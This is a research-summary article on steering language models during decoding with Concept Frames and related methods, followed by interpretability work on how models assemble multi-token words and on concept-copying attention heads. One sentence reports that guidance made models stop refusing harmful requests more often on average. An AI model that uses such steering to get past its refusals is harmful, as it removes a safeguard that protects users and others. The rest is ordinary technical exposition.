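Most of the experiments use a contrast between two concepts, such as woman minus man. When Valois and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to describe men, the unguided model wrote mainly about family roles. Guiding it towards woman minus man strengthened that emphasis, while man minus woman produced text about men as providers for their families. When asked to describe women, the unguided model again listed family roles. Woman minus man shifted the answer towards biological traits, and man minus woman shifted it towards leadership and social standing.

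The examples are useful because readers can see these changes in the text. But they are a handful of outputs for prompts and concepts that Valois and colleagues picked as likely to reveal bias, so they don't show how often guidance has such an effect.

The larger experiment used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B and at least 1,000 prompts in each of the eight languages the model supports. Limited computing resources restricted it to two contrasts, woman minus man and black minus white. Valois and colleagues tracked the projection of the model's hidden states onto each contrast as the text grew. Positive values mean the states lie towards "woman" or "black", and negative values mean they lie towards "man" or "white".

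The projection started near zero for all the texts. Without guidance, it then drifted towards "man" and "white". Guidance countered this drift more strongly as k increased: k = 3 kept the projection around zero for woman minus man, and k = 2 was enough to reverse the drift for black minus white.

At k = 2, most languages followed similar curves, but Hindi and Thai moved much further. These are the only two non-European languages of the eight, and Valois and colleagues suggest that the model processes them differently. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average effect was similar for most languages, but the results for Hindi and Thai varied more, which Valois and colleagues attribute to the model's limited ability in those languages.

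The prompts could also have played a part, since the researchers supplemented the Hindi and Thai ones from question-answering datasets, but they did the same for German and Italian, and neither stood out. The tokenizer is another possible cause. If it splits Hindi and Thai words into more pieces, guidance can intervene more often within each word. Testing this would require comparing results per word instead of per token.

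Valois and colleagues also subtracted the unguided projection from the guided one for individual prompts, in several model families. Most of the differences were close to zero, which they expected because most of the prompts have nothing to do with either contrast. A few prompts with large shifts can therefore account for much of an average curve. Model size made little difference, except that the results for Phi 3 small varied widely. The woman minus man contrast produced slightly more variation than black minus white in all the models.

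### Loops and long answers

Most of the sample texts are fluent, but they become less fluent and less coherent as k increases. Valois and colleagues show this with answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, guided by the contrast good minus evil, in which k is set too high. Some guided texts repeat themselves in a loop. Ordinary top-k sampling has a similar weakness at high k, but it at least draws unlikely tokens less often than likely ones.

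Guided answers also tend to be too long. A model ends its answer by choosing a special end token, which is unlikely to give the best fit with a concept such as "woman". At k = 3, even an end token with a probability of 90% has to beat two other candidates on fit before the text can stop. Valois and colleagues call constant steering impractical and say the method needs tuning so that it acts only at selected points.

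### A measure that the method maximises

These experiments mainly measure the projection onto the same Concept Frame that selected the tokens. For any given text, the best of three candidates scores at least as high as the best of the first two, so the next token's score can't fall as k increases, whatever the frame represents. This isn't strictly guaranteed over a whole text, because different choices lead to different continuations, but a larger k still favours higher scores at every step.

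A meaningless frame would show the same growth. If the candidates' scores were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average winning score would be 0 for k = 1, 0.56 for k = 2 and 0.85 for k = 3. A rising curve confirms that the program selects the highest-scoring candidate, but not that readers would notice the concept in the text.

The experiment would be informative if it also tested guidance with random frames, to show how much of the shift is specific to a concept, and had human raters, or a classifier not used in the selection, judge whether the concept appears in the text. The near-zero change for most prompts matters more than the rising averages, because it means the method often hardly changes even the score it maximises.

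The evidence for bias has a similar weakness. Valois and colleagues interpret the unguided drift towards "man" and "white" as a sign of bias in the model. But hidden states may drift along many directions as a model moves from reading a question to writing an answer, and it is unclear how unusual this drift is without curves for unrelated frames. The first noun sense of "black" in WordNet is also the colour, so the contrast black minus white may have little to do with race.

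Only one test used an outside criterion, which was how often models stopped refusing harmful requests. The average was higher with guidance, but results were mixed across models. Projection onto the guiding concept is a metric that another black box could simply maximise, and Valois and colleagues note that some researchers value a strong theoretical basis above such metrics.

### Keeping the model's own probabilities

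Researchers steered models during generation, without retraining them, well before Concept Frames. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) guided OpenAI's early model GPT-2 with either a list of topic words or a small classifier. Before each new token, their method (PPLM) adjusts the model's stored activations in the direction that raises the topic or classifier score. It also keeps the new probabilities close to the original ones, because maximising the score alone soon makes the text unnatural.

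Dathathri and colleagues considered choosing the next token with the highest classifier score, which is close to what concept-guided decoding does within its list of candidate tokens. They decided against it because it limits variety and can produce degenerate text.

Unlike the frame experiments, the PPLM evaluation used human raters. They judged 52% of the PPLM texts to be on topic when the method generated several texts and kept the best, compared with 11% for ordinary GPT-2. Average fluency fell only from 3.60 to 3.52 out of 5. For positive and negative sentiment, the success rate rose from 19% to 74%, with a larger loss of fluency, from 3.54 to 3.29. When a separate classifier trained on different data judged the texts, sentiment accuracy rose less, from 52% to 79%.

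Other methods change only the probabilities. *GeDi* (2020) guides one language model with another that has learned to distinguish classes of text. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, multiply the probability of each candidate token by a classifier's estimate that the finished text will have an attribute a:

P(token | text, a) ∝ P(token | text) · P(a | text, token)

They train the classifier on unfinished texts, each labeled with the outcome of the finished text, so it can give a higher score to a token that makes the desired outcome more likely later. In one of their examples about space, the model writes "mysterious ship" although "ship" isn't on the list of space words, because the phrase leads easily to a word that is. The fit to a Concept Frame depends on a hidden state trained to predict the next token, and doesn't estimate how the text will turn out.

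Yang and Klein tested their method on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. They gave GPT-2 the first line of each couplet, and it had to write a second line that had the right metre and rhyme and ended a sentence. The method raised the success rate from 0 to 44%, but it lowered the average grammar score from 0.52 to 0.44 and raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, from 44 to 71.

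Most methods of this kind add a weighted score to the model's log-probability:

score(token) = log P(token | text) + s · fit(token)

With the invented numbers for "I like", any strength s between about 4 and 54 selects "fruits" from all four candidates. A lower strength gives "beef", and a higher one gives "leaf". Concept-guided decoding corresponds to an infinite s, so only the length of the candidate list guards against unlikely tokens. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) explains more generally that a decoder that only maximises a reward can produce unnatural text that is unlikely under the original model. The paper's method is therefore designed to increase the reward while staying close to the model's distribution.

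The main advantage of Concept Frames over these methods is that WordNet supplies the concepts ready-made, whereas Yang and Klein have to train a classifier for each new attribute. Concept Frames could also use a weighted score that adds the log-probability to the frame correlation. This would keep the same concepts while again favoring more probable tokens.

### Control against fluency in newer work

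A weighted score still involves a trade-off between control and fluency. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found that stronger control makes text less fluent and leads to repetition or drift in meaning.

In *ECO Decoding*, Shin, Kim and Ko (2025) measured the trade-off in chatbot replies that were supposed to express a given emotion or perform a given function, such as asking a question. They tested three weighted methods, including that of Yang and Klein. As the strength increased, more replies had the right attribute, but grammar scores fell. With the smallest model (176 million parameters), grammar scores rose slightly before falling.

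Their remedy is to change the steering strength at every token according to entropy, which measures how evenly the language model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The lower the entropy, the more weight the model's own probabilities get relative to the attribute classifier. Shin and colleagues found that entropy was lower for prepositions than for nouns and adjectives, so this rule mostly steers words that carry meaning rather than grammatical words. It would also help keep steering from replacing "ivore" after "herb".

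To compare the methods fairly, Shin and colleagues set each one to match the grammar score of the uncontrolled model. Varying the strength raised the emotion accuracy of the Yang and Klein method from 77% to 81%, according to a classifier separate from the one that guided the text. In a test with Llama 2 7B and another weighted method, the gain was only 0.2 percentage points. Three human raters also preferred the varying strength with the small model. For emotional replies, their average score rose from 2.82 to 3.19 out of 5 for having the right emotion, and from 2.75 to 3.15 for making sense.

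*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) is a method for making models follow system prompts, which are standing instructions from a developer. Like concept-guided decoding with k = 10, it chooses among the ten most likely tokens, but it keeps the model's own scores. It adds two weighted scores to these. One is learned and measures how well each token follows the instructions, and the other measures how much the system prompt raises the token's chances. With both weights at zero, the method is ordinary greedy decoding, even though the list still has ten tokens.

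On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average score for following instructions rose from 3.25 to 3.95 out of 5. GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores, and DeepSeek-V3 ranked the methods it compared in the same order. On a separate test, where a program checks whether answers follow the instructions, the success rate rose from 32% to 41%. Both measures are external to the method, but they test instruction following and don't directly measure single concepts.

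The marks were highest when the learned score had a moderate weight and fell when the weight was large. The second score also became slightly less helpful at its highest setting. Kim and colleagues warn that their method may still select high-scoring tokens that make the text less fluent or relevant, and that limiting the choice to likely tokens only reduces this risk. They tested this limit together with the model's own scores, so it is unlikely to be enough by itself.

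Kim and colleagues' timings also suggest a faster way to use concepts. Their full method took 2.18 times as long per token as ordinary decoding. ARGS, an older method that ranks candidate tokens with a separate reward model, took 5.13 times as long, and DeAL, which looks several tokens ahead, took 16.83 times as long. The learned score alone took 1.04 times as long, because it is computed for every candidate from the current state and the token's fixed output vector, without running the model on each continuation. A concept-guided method could do something similar by comparing each candidate's unembedding vector with the concept. This would measure how well the candidate itself fits the concept with almost no extra computation, but it would ignore how the candidate changes the model's next hidden state.

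## How models join the pieces of a word into one vector

Frames consist of output vectors, which a model uses to write words. But most of the evidence suggests that when a model reads a word, it combines the tokens in its early layers and keeps the whole word in the hidden state of the last token. Researchers call this process detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which is split into the tokens "Libert" and "arian".

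The last token is the natural place to represent the whole word, because a hidden state depends only on the text so far. At "Space", the text could still be about the Space Needle in Seattle, a space station or the film *Space Jam*. Some names become clear before their last token. Feucht and colleagues point out that "The", "E" and "iff" may already be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower.

### Token erasure

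Feucht and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at a word's last token contains a list of the word's tokens. They trained linear probes on hidden states that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B produced for general text. Each probe used a hidden state from one layer to predict the token at the same position or a nearby one. They then applied the probes to names such as "Star Wars" and to multi-token words from Wikipedia.

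The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of these names and words, but not at other positions. For "northeastern" (n+ort+he+astern), a probe on the hidden state at "astern" would soon fail to identify the previous token, "he", or even the current one, "astern". Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure and suggest that a representation of the whole word overwrites the information about its tokens.

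The drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of names, so it can't be due to the probes having seen too few names in training. One-token names also kept nearly all the information about the token before them. But "erasure" is too strong a word, because a failed linear probe shows only that the information no longer lies along the directions the probe learned. Later experiments found that models can often output all the tokens of a word from this one vector, so the information must survive in some other form.

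Feucht and colleagues used the effect to search for the units that a model treats as words. Let δ be the fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token. A sequence of n tokens then gets the score

ψ = [δ(last token) ± δ(earlier tokens)] / (1 + 2n)

For each token in the sequence, the second term adds the δ for each of the two tokens before it if that earlier token is inside the sequence, and subtracts it if it is outside. Suppose "Calgary" is split into "Cal", "g" and "ary", and every δ is 0.7 within the name and 0.1 for the text before it. The name scores (4 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.1)/7 = 0.36. The fragment "g+ary" scores only −0.02, because the loss of information about "Cal" now lowers the score.

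The method extracted about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 and 900 for Llama 3 from 500 Wikipedia articles. Multi-token words or names made up 44.9% of the Llama 2 sequences but only 5% of the Llama 3 sequences, because Llama 3's vocabulary is four times larger and so splits fewer words into several tokens. The Llama 3 sequences included phrases such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". The method found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles, so it gives examples of a model's implicit vocabulary rather than a usable list.

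### The inner lexicon

If the last token's hidden state holds the whole word, it should be possible to read the word from it. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first checked whether Llama 2 7B distinguishes words from nonwords, which they made by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 real words while keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier that compared each hidden state with its four nearest neighbours told words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13. Accuracy was only 61% when it used the second-to-last token. The distinction between words and nonwords therefore depends on completing the word, not just on seeing tokens that often occur together.

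They then tried to identify each word. In the first test, they split ordinary one-token words into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats", and checked whether the last hidden state was closest to the input vector of the original word. In the second, they added a typo, which usually also splits a word into several tokens.

A word outside the model's vocabulary has no vector of its own to compare with the hidden state. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state of the word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. The model then had to generate all the word's tokens from a single vector of a kind it had never received as input.

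| Llama 2 7B | Words recovered at the best layer | Words recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| One-token words split into pieces | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Misspelled words | about 40% | 66% |
| Words outside the vocabulary | 64% | 77.4% |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an inner lexicon larger than its token vocabulary. They suggest that the 22.6% of words the model never repeated may be missing from this lexicon. Another possibility is that the model represents these words in a form that this prompt cannot bring out.

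The feed-forward blocks seem to supply much of the word's representation. Their outputs often matched the whole word a few layers before the hidden state did. For split words such as "eat+ing", Kaplan and colleagues removed only the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, in about 5% of layers. Recovery fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had almost no effect. They used the same measure to select the outputs and to judge the result, so some of that drop was expected.

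A second experiment avoids this problem by having the model give the capitals of countries whose names had been split. Accuracy was 88% when the researchers removed nothing, 74% when they removed random outputs, and 41% when they removed the outputs that matched the country's name.

Attention contributes earlier, in the first two or three layers. There, the second token of a two-token word attended strongly to the first, and more strongly than a one-token word attended to the word before it. After those layers, this attention fell by up to 90%.

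The merged vectors also work as new vocabulary entries. Kaplan and colleagues used a short training run to convert them into input and output vectors, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On English Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original. Entries made by averaging a word's token vectors reduced the score to 47.3%. Across three datasets, the merged entries reduced the number of tokens in the text by 10.5–14.5%.

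### Two stages at layer 1

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, also split one-token words to find out which parts of a model build the word. They use the vector of the intact word as the correct answer. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the last hidden states of the split word and the intact word near the end of the model (layer 30 of 32 in Llama 2 7B).

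Some splits preserve the model's predictions much better than others. After "ad+vanced", the model predicts almost the same continuations as after "advanced". After "advance+d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet". The most likely next token matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

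Busigin and Pinter paired splits that worked with splits that failed, choosing pairs that shared one token. They used activation patching, which copies the output of one component from one run of the model into another and lets the second run continue. For example, they copied an output from "po+or" into "err+or" and measured how close the result came to the vector for "poor". A score of 0% means no change, and 100% means the patched word came as close as the successful split did.

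| | Same last token | Same first token |
|---|---|---|
| Successful split (canonicity) | po+or (0.91) | fo+lder (0.94) |
| Failed split (canonicity) | err+or (0.48) | fo+od (0.51) |
| Gap closed by layer 1 attention | 53% | 1% |
| Gap closed by layer 1 feed-forward block | at most 28% | 53% |

The numbering starts at 0, so layer 1 is the second layer. When the two words share their last token, any difference between them has to reach that token's position through attention, and copying the attention output closes about half the gap. When they share their first token, attention delivers almost the same vector in both runs, so copying it changes nothing. The difference then comes from the feed-forward block, which combines that vector with the last token.

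Two controls support this reading. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap. Copying attention output between ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", closed 6.2%, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. The patch also raised the share of failed splits whose top next-token prediction matched that of the source word from 3.5% to 27.6%, though successful splits reached 60.4%.

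Three attention heads account for most of the attention output's effect, but their outputs point only slightly towards the intact word's input vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. The attention output doesn't yet contain the finished word, and the feed-forward block turns this weak signal into something much closer to it.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the block as a memory from which the model retrieves words. Busigin and Pinter disagree because canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as they scaled the block's output from zero to its normal size, and they would expect a lookup to produce a jump. But scaling a retrieved vector would also change the cosine similarity smoothly, so varying the block's input would be a better test.

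Models need more layers to join words that are split into more tokens, but the number of layers doesn't grow in proportion to the number of tokens. In Llama 2 7B, copying the full hidden state at the last token closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words split into two tokens, layer 5 for three tokens and layer 6 for six. The middle tokens relay information from the first token to the last. Disrupting all of them at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words.

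### Position encoding and depth

Attention does not account for token order by itself, so a model needs another way to represent it. Older models often add a learned vector for each absolute position, such as 5th or 6th. Rotary encoding instead rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. A third method, ALiBi, lowers attention scores as the distance between tokens grows.

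Busigin and Pinter found both stages in all twelve models they tested, but at different depths. The table gives the first layer at which copying the last token's hidden state closed 80% of the gap.

| Position encoding | Models | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

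The models did not divide into these groups by size, training data or tokenizer. GPT-J and GPT-Neo have the same training data and tokenizer, but GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, needs one layer to join two tokens, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, needs five. Busigin and Pinter suggest that relative distances let an attention head find the previous token directly, whereas a model with absolute positions must first determine which token that is. They have not tested this explanation, and confirming it would require comparing two models that differ only in their position encoding.

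The early layers also show whether the merging will succeed. Busigin and Pinter used the difference between the average hidden states of successful and failed splits as a probe. At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful split scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on isolated words still reached 0.91 on new words in sentences.

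These figures cover only clear cases, because Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of splits. Flagging every badly merged word in a text would be harder.

### How models cope with unusual splits

If models assemble words from their pieces, they should cope with pieces they rarely or never saw in training. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three instruction-tuned models the same text split at random and split into single characters, and compared their scores on 20 benchmarks. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) did the same on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept.

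| Study | Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma 3 12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen 3 8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

The tasks differ, so the two studies are only roughly comparable, but Llama 3.1 8B clearly lost more in the multilingual tests. Languages whose words normally take more tokens were more sensitive to unusual splits. Most of the gap remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used unusual splits with about as many tokens as the normal ones, so longer inputs do not explain the losses. These results matter for the account of detokenization because its evidence comes mainly from English.

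The merged vector also seems to keep some trace of how the word was split. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of words, one misspelled and the other correct but oddly split, and asked it to choose the misspelled one. The base and instruction-tuned versions both performed close to chance, although both could repeat more than 90% of oddly split words correctly.

This may explain why base models continued such text with nonsense like "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues think that base models imitate apparent spelling mistakes, while instruction tuning teaches models to answer fluently whatever the prompt looks like.

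Splitting text differently from how the tokenizer normally does can improve a model's accuracy. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a number in threes from the left. Grouping them from the right, as people do when they put commas in large numbers, raised accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, examined the hidden states of three models as they read text one character at a time. They counted a normal token as recovered if its input vector was among the five best matches for any of these hidden states. At the best layer, the models recovered between 51% and 97% of the tokens.

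When Yang and colleagues blocked attention between the characters of the same token in the first five layers, they could recover fewer tokens. Accuracy on questions also fell when they blocked it from an early layer onwards, but fell much less when they blocked it only in later layers. Removing the recovered token's direction from the hidden states similarly lowered accuracy, so the models use these word representations when they answer.

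The overall share of tokens a model recovers is still a poor guide to its robustness. On one set of science questions, Qwen 2.5 7B recovered 54% of tokens and lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points. Timing may be part of the reason. Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers, and removing those caused most of the damage. It recovered the rest too late to make much difference.

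### What happens to the order of the tokens

A model needs the order of the tokens to distinguish "ad+mit" from "mit+ad". The early layers use that order to compute the vector at the last position, so "admit" and "mitad" can have different vectors without any later layer keeping a list of their tokens. Later attention heads can read the whole word from that single position.

Under the frame hypothesis, the frames for "poor" and "po+or" have a correlation of 0 if all the token vectors are at right angles. But the hidden states that Llama 2 7B computes for the two tokenizations have a cosine similarity of 0.91. The merged vector is clearly the better description for reading, at least when the merging succeeds.

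Frames may still be useful for writing, because a model has to turn a word back into tokens in the right order. Feucht and colleagues mention earlier work on neurons in late layers that seem to do this. Such a neuron might respond to "st" and promote "rag" as the next piece of "straggler". The model therefore has to be able to recover the order from the word vector and the text written so far, but it doesn't have to store the order in a frame.

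### Names and longer phrases

Busigin and Pinter could test only words that also exist as single tokens. Rare words, technical terms and most names have no single-token vector to compare against, and neither do phrases, so studies of them have to use less direct measures.

Short fixed phrases seem to follow the same pattern as words. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) examined "hot dog" in the small model Phi-2. Replacing the hidden state of "dog" at layer 2 with the one from "cold dog" removed the food meaning, and the model continued with "panting heavily". Replacing the hidden state of "hot" had little effect, because the model had already copied its information to "dog". By layer 20, changing "dog" no longer mattered, because the meaning had moved to the next word, "was". A phrase's meaning may therefore be available at its last token only in some layers.

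Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, found a similar sequence for "a piece of cake" in Gemma 2 2B. Attention between the words occurred in layers 0 to 2. By layer 4, the last hidden state of "That was a piece of cake" had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that of "That was easy". For variants such as "a slice of cake", the similarity stayed below about 0.45. Most of the computation took place at the last token.

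The evidence is less clear for longer technical terms. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) patched the names of drug groups in two Llama-based models and found the strongest effects at tokens in the middle of the name, not at the end. However, the names in their example, "vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents", both end in "agents", so the model may finish processing the informative word before it reaches the end of the name.

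Khwaja and colleagues also found that probes on single tokens performed near chance, while probes on the sum of all the tokens were almost perfect. They conclude that the meaning is spread across the tokens. But each probe only had to distinguish two fixed names, such as "adrenergic alpha-agonists" and "adrenergic alpha-antagonists". The sums of their token vectors differ before the first layer, whatever the names mean, so this test doesn't show how the model represents the whole phrase.

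Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) show the clearest limit in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They trained a prompt vector that made a model write out a name from the hidden state of the name's last token. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, but only 9% of random three-token sequences. A name's frequency in the training data affected success more than its length did. When the model could also copy from the original text, the success rate rose to 93%.

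Morand and colleagues conclude that models do not generally store a whole name in its last token. Their test requires the exact wording, so it counts "New York City" as a failure when the name is "NYC". Many of the other errors were also close in meaning to the original name. A vector can therefore represent roughly what a name refers to without containing all its tokens. For a rare name, the model may need attention to copy the missing tokens from the earlier text. If so, moving only the last hidden state to another prompt would lose part of the name.

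## Attention heads that copy whole words, and arithmetic on their meanings

Once the last token of a word holds a vector for the whole word, attention can copy that vector to other positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel (32 in Llama 2 7B), and each head determines which earlier positions to read and what to add to the current hidden state. Some heads copy single tokens, while others seem to copy the meaning of a whole word.

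### Copying tokens and copying words

Induction means copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads as those that promote B after the sequence A B … A. Take the text "I hear the cardinals! I hear the", where the tokenizer splits "cardinals" into "card" and "inals". An early head stores, at the position of "card", the information that the previous token was "the". At the final "the", an induction head uses that information to attend to "card" and raises its probability. One token later, the same process produces "inals". It works for any repeated sequence, including nonsense, but only one token at a time.

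Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, searched for heads that copy the whole word at once. They call these concept induction heads, and the older kind token induction heads. To find them, they took the output of one head at the final "the" and patched it into a prompt that ended in the same words but didn't contain "cardinals". They then appended "card" and measured the probability of "inals":

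concept-copying score = P(inals | patched) − P(inals | not patched)

A head that copies only the next token would make "card" more likely but have no effect on what follows it. A head that copies the whole word leaves it in the hidden state at "the", where later layers can still read it when the model reaches "card". For the token-copying score, Feucht and colleagues used random tokens and measured the probability of the next one. They also checked the second random token, where the effects were weaker, so concept heads don't simply copy lists of tokens.

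The scores are tiny. Even the best concept head in Llama 2 7B raised the probability by only 0.0011, about ten times as much as the second-best head. In all four models tested (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B), heads with high concept scores tended to attend to the last tokens of multi-token words, but the correlation was noisy and a few heads did both kinds of copying.

Removing many heads at once gives stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues replaced the output of each top-scoring head with its average over ordinary text, then gave the model lists of ten words to copy or translate, with the first nine answers filled in. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B.

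| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | large loss | little loss |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | little loss | large loss |
| Copying English words | little loss | little loss |

A model can still copy English words after either intervention because it can copy them with either kind of head. The separation was weaker for single-token words and in some of the other models. Removing concept heads also hurt the copying of nonsense in OLMo, and removing token heads also hurt translation in Pythia. Pythia had much less training than the others, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated.

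When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked the models to copy text exactly, the models paraphrased it instead. For example, Llama 2 changed "in many cases" to "many times", and Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which a person may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

Concept heads seem to develop without much training in literal copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on tokens it could have predicted by induction, which made up 31.7% of the training text. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Concept heads still formed, and by the end of training the model was slightly better than the ordinary one at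 translating single words (6.1% against 4.3%), though both were poor at it.

The distinction has also been useful outside copying tasks. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) used the same approach to study how models track which pronoun belongs to which person, and found a small set of concept-copying heads whose removal greatly reduced accuracy.

### Is the copied meaning independent of language?

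Feucht and colleagues tested what concept heads carry by patching their outputs from one translation prompt into another. In the first prompt, Llama 2 7B was translating the Spanish word "niño" (child) into Italian. They inserted the outputs of the top 80 concept heads into a second prompt, which asked for a Chinese translation of a Japanese word with a different meaning. The model wrote "孩子", the Chinese for "child". Feucht's slides *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (2026) report a success rate of almost 40%, close to the model's normal accuracy in translating from Japanese to Chinese.

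The heads therefore carry something that the model can express in a third language, different from those of the original word and its intended translation. But the result would be the same if the heads carried an English meaning that later layers translated into Chinese. Feucht and colleagues expect some bias towards English because the models trained mainly on English text.

The task was also easier because the researchers patched the heads again at every new token, so no single vector had to supply a whole multi-token answer. It was easier still because they accepted any answer that contained a correct translation or formed part of one.

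Other heads, called function vector heads, select the output language. Their outputs make a model perform the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. When Feucht and colleagues patched these heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. Patching them from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese didn't change the output language, so the effect depends on the languages.

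The two groups of heads overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score was also the strongest function vector head. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) found that the most important translation heads in Llama 3.1 8B are largely the same across language pairs, which also suggests that the model does not have a separate mechanism for each pair.

### Turning the heads into a lens

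If concept heads extract meaning, their weights should show where in a hidden state the meaning is. A head multiplies the hidden state it reads by a value matrix V and then by an output matrix O. The product OV determines what the head would write if it attended only to that position. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, add up these products for the 80 best concept heads:

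L = Σ O_h V_h

They call L the concept lens. When they apply it to the hidden state at "inals" and compare the result with the model's output vocabulary, the top words concern birds, Catholicism or sport, depending on the text before "cardinals". Using the top 80 token heads instead gives a token lens, which reveals information about spelling.

They used the lenses to test the old analogy arithmetic on hidden states. For "Athens is to Greece as Beijing is to China", the procedure has five steps:

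1. Run "She travelled to Athens" through Llama 2 7B, and do the same separately for Greece, China, Beijing and every other word in the task.
2. Save the hidden state at the last token of each word ("ens" for "Ath+ens") at one chosen layer.
3. Multiply each saved vector by L.
4. Compute L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China.
5. Check whether the nearest of all the transformed word vectors is the one for Beijing.

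With the concept lens, the nearest word was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the raw hidden states. The 80% matched the model's accuracy when it was given five examples and asked for the answer directly. For analogies such as "code is to coding as dance is to dancing", the token lens raised accuracy from about 30% to about 80%.

### Why the pattern can be hidden

A raw hidden state contains much more than a word's meaning, including its spelling, its grammatical form and what may come next. Feucht's slides illustrate this with a plane for meaning and a separate axis for the first letter. The table below gives an example with invented numbers. The first coordinate identifies the country, the second is 1 for a capital, and the third is the position of the first letter in the alphabet. Athens − Greece + China equals (3, 1, −3).

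| Word | Vector | Distance from the result | Distance without the third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | (1, 1, 1) | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Greece | (1, 0, 7) | 10.2 | 2.2 |
| China | (3, 0, 3) | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Beijing | (3, 1, 2) | 5.0 | 0 |

With all three coordinates, the word nearest to the result is Athens. First letters don't follow the analogy, so the third coordinate of the result matches no word. Projecting onto the first two coordinates removes this error, and the result matches Beijing exactly.

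If each hidden state is the sum of a part s that follows the analogy and a part r that doesn't, the analogy's error is r(Athens) − r(Greece) + r(China) − r(Beijing). If the four r terms are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the error has four times the variance of a single r term. A good lens shrinks r much more than s.

A lens that shrank all the words to the same point would also make the error vanish, but it would fail the nearest-neighbour test. The test keeps "China" among the candidates, so adding Athens − Greece to China has to move the result closer to Beijing than to China. If China were excluded, Beijing could pass just by being the closest other word to China.

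Feucht and colleagues chose the heads for copying, not for analogies, which also counts in the lens's favour. Summing all the model's heads worked less well for most tasks, though not for adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. A random set of 80 heads would have been a closer control.

Each head's matrix has rank at most 128, but the 80 matrices in the lens together span all 4,096 dimensions, so the lens is not strictly a projection onto a smaller space. Feucht and colleagues therefore tried keeping only its strongest dimensions. Accuracy stayed about the same with 256 of them, so the useful information fits into a small part of the space, and the extra dimensions do little harm.

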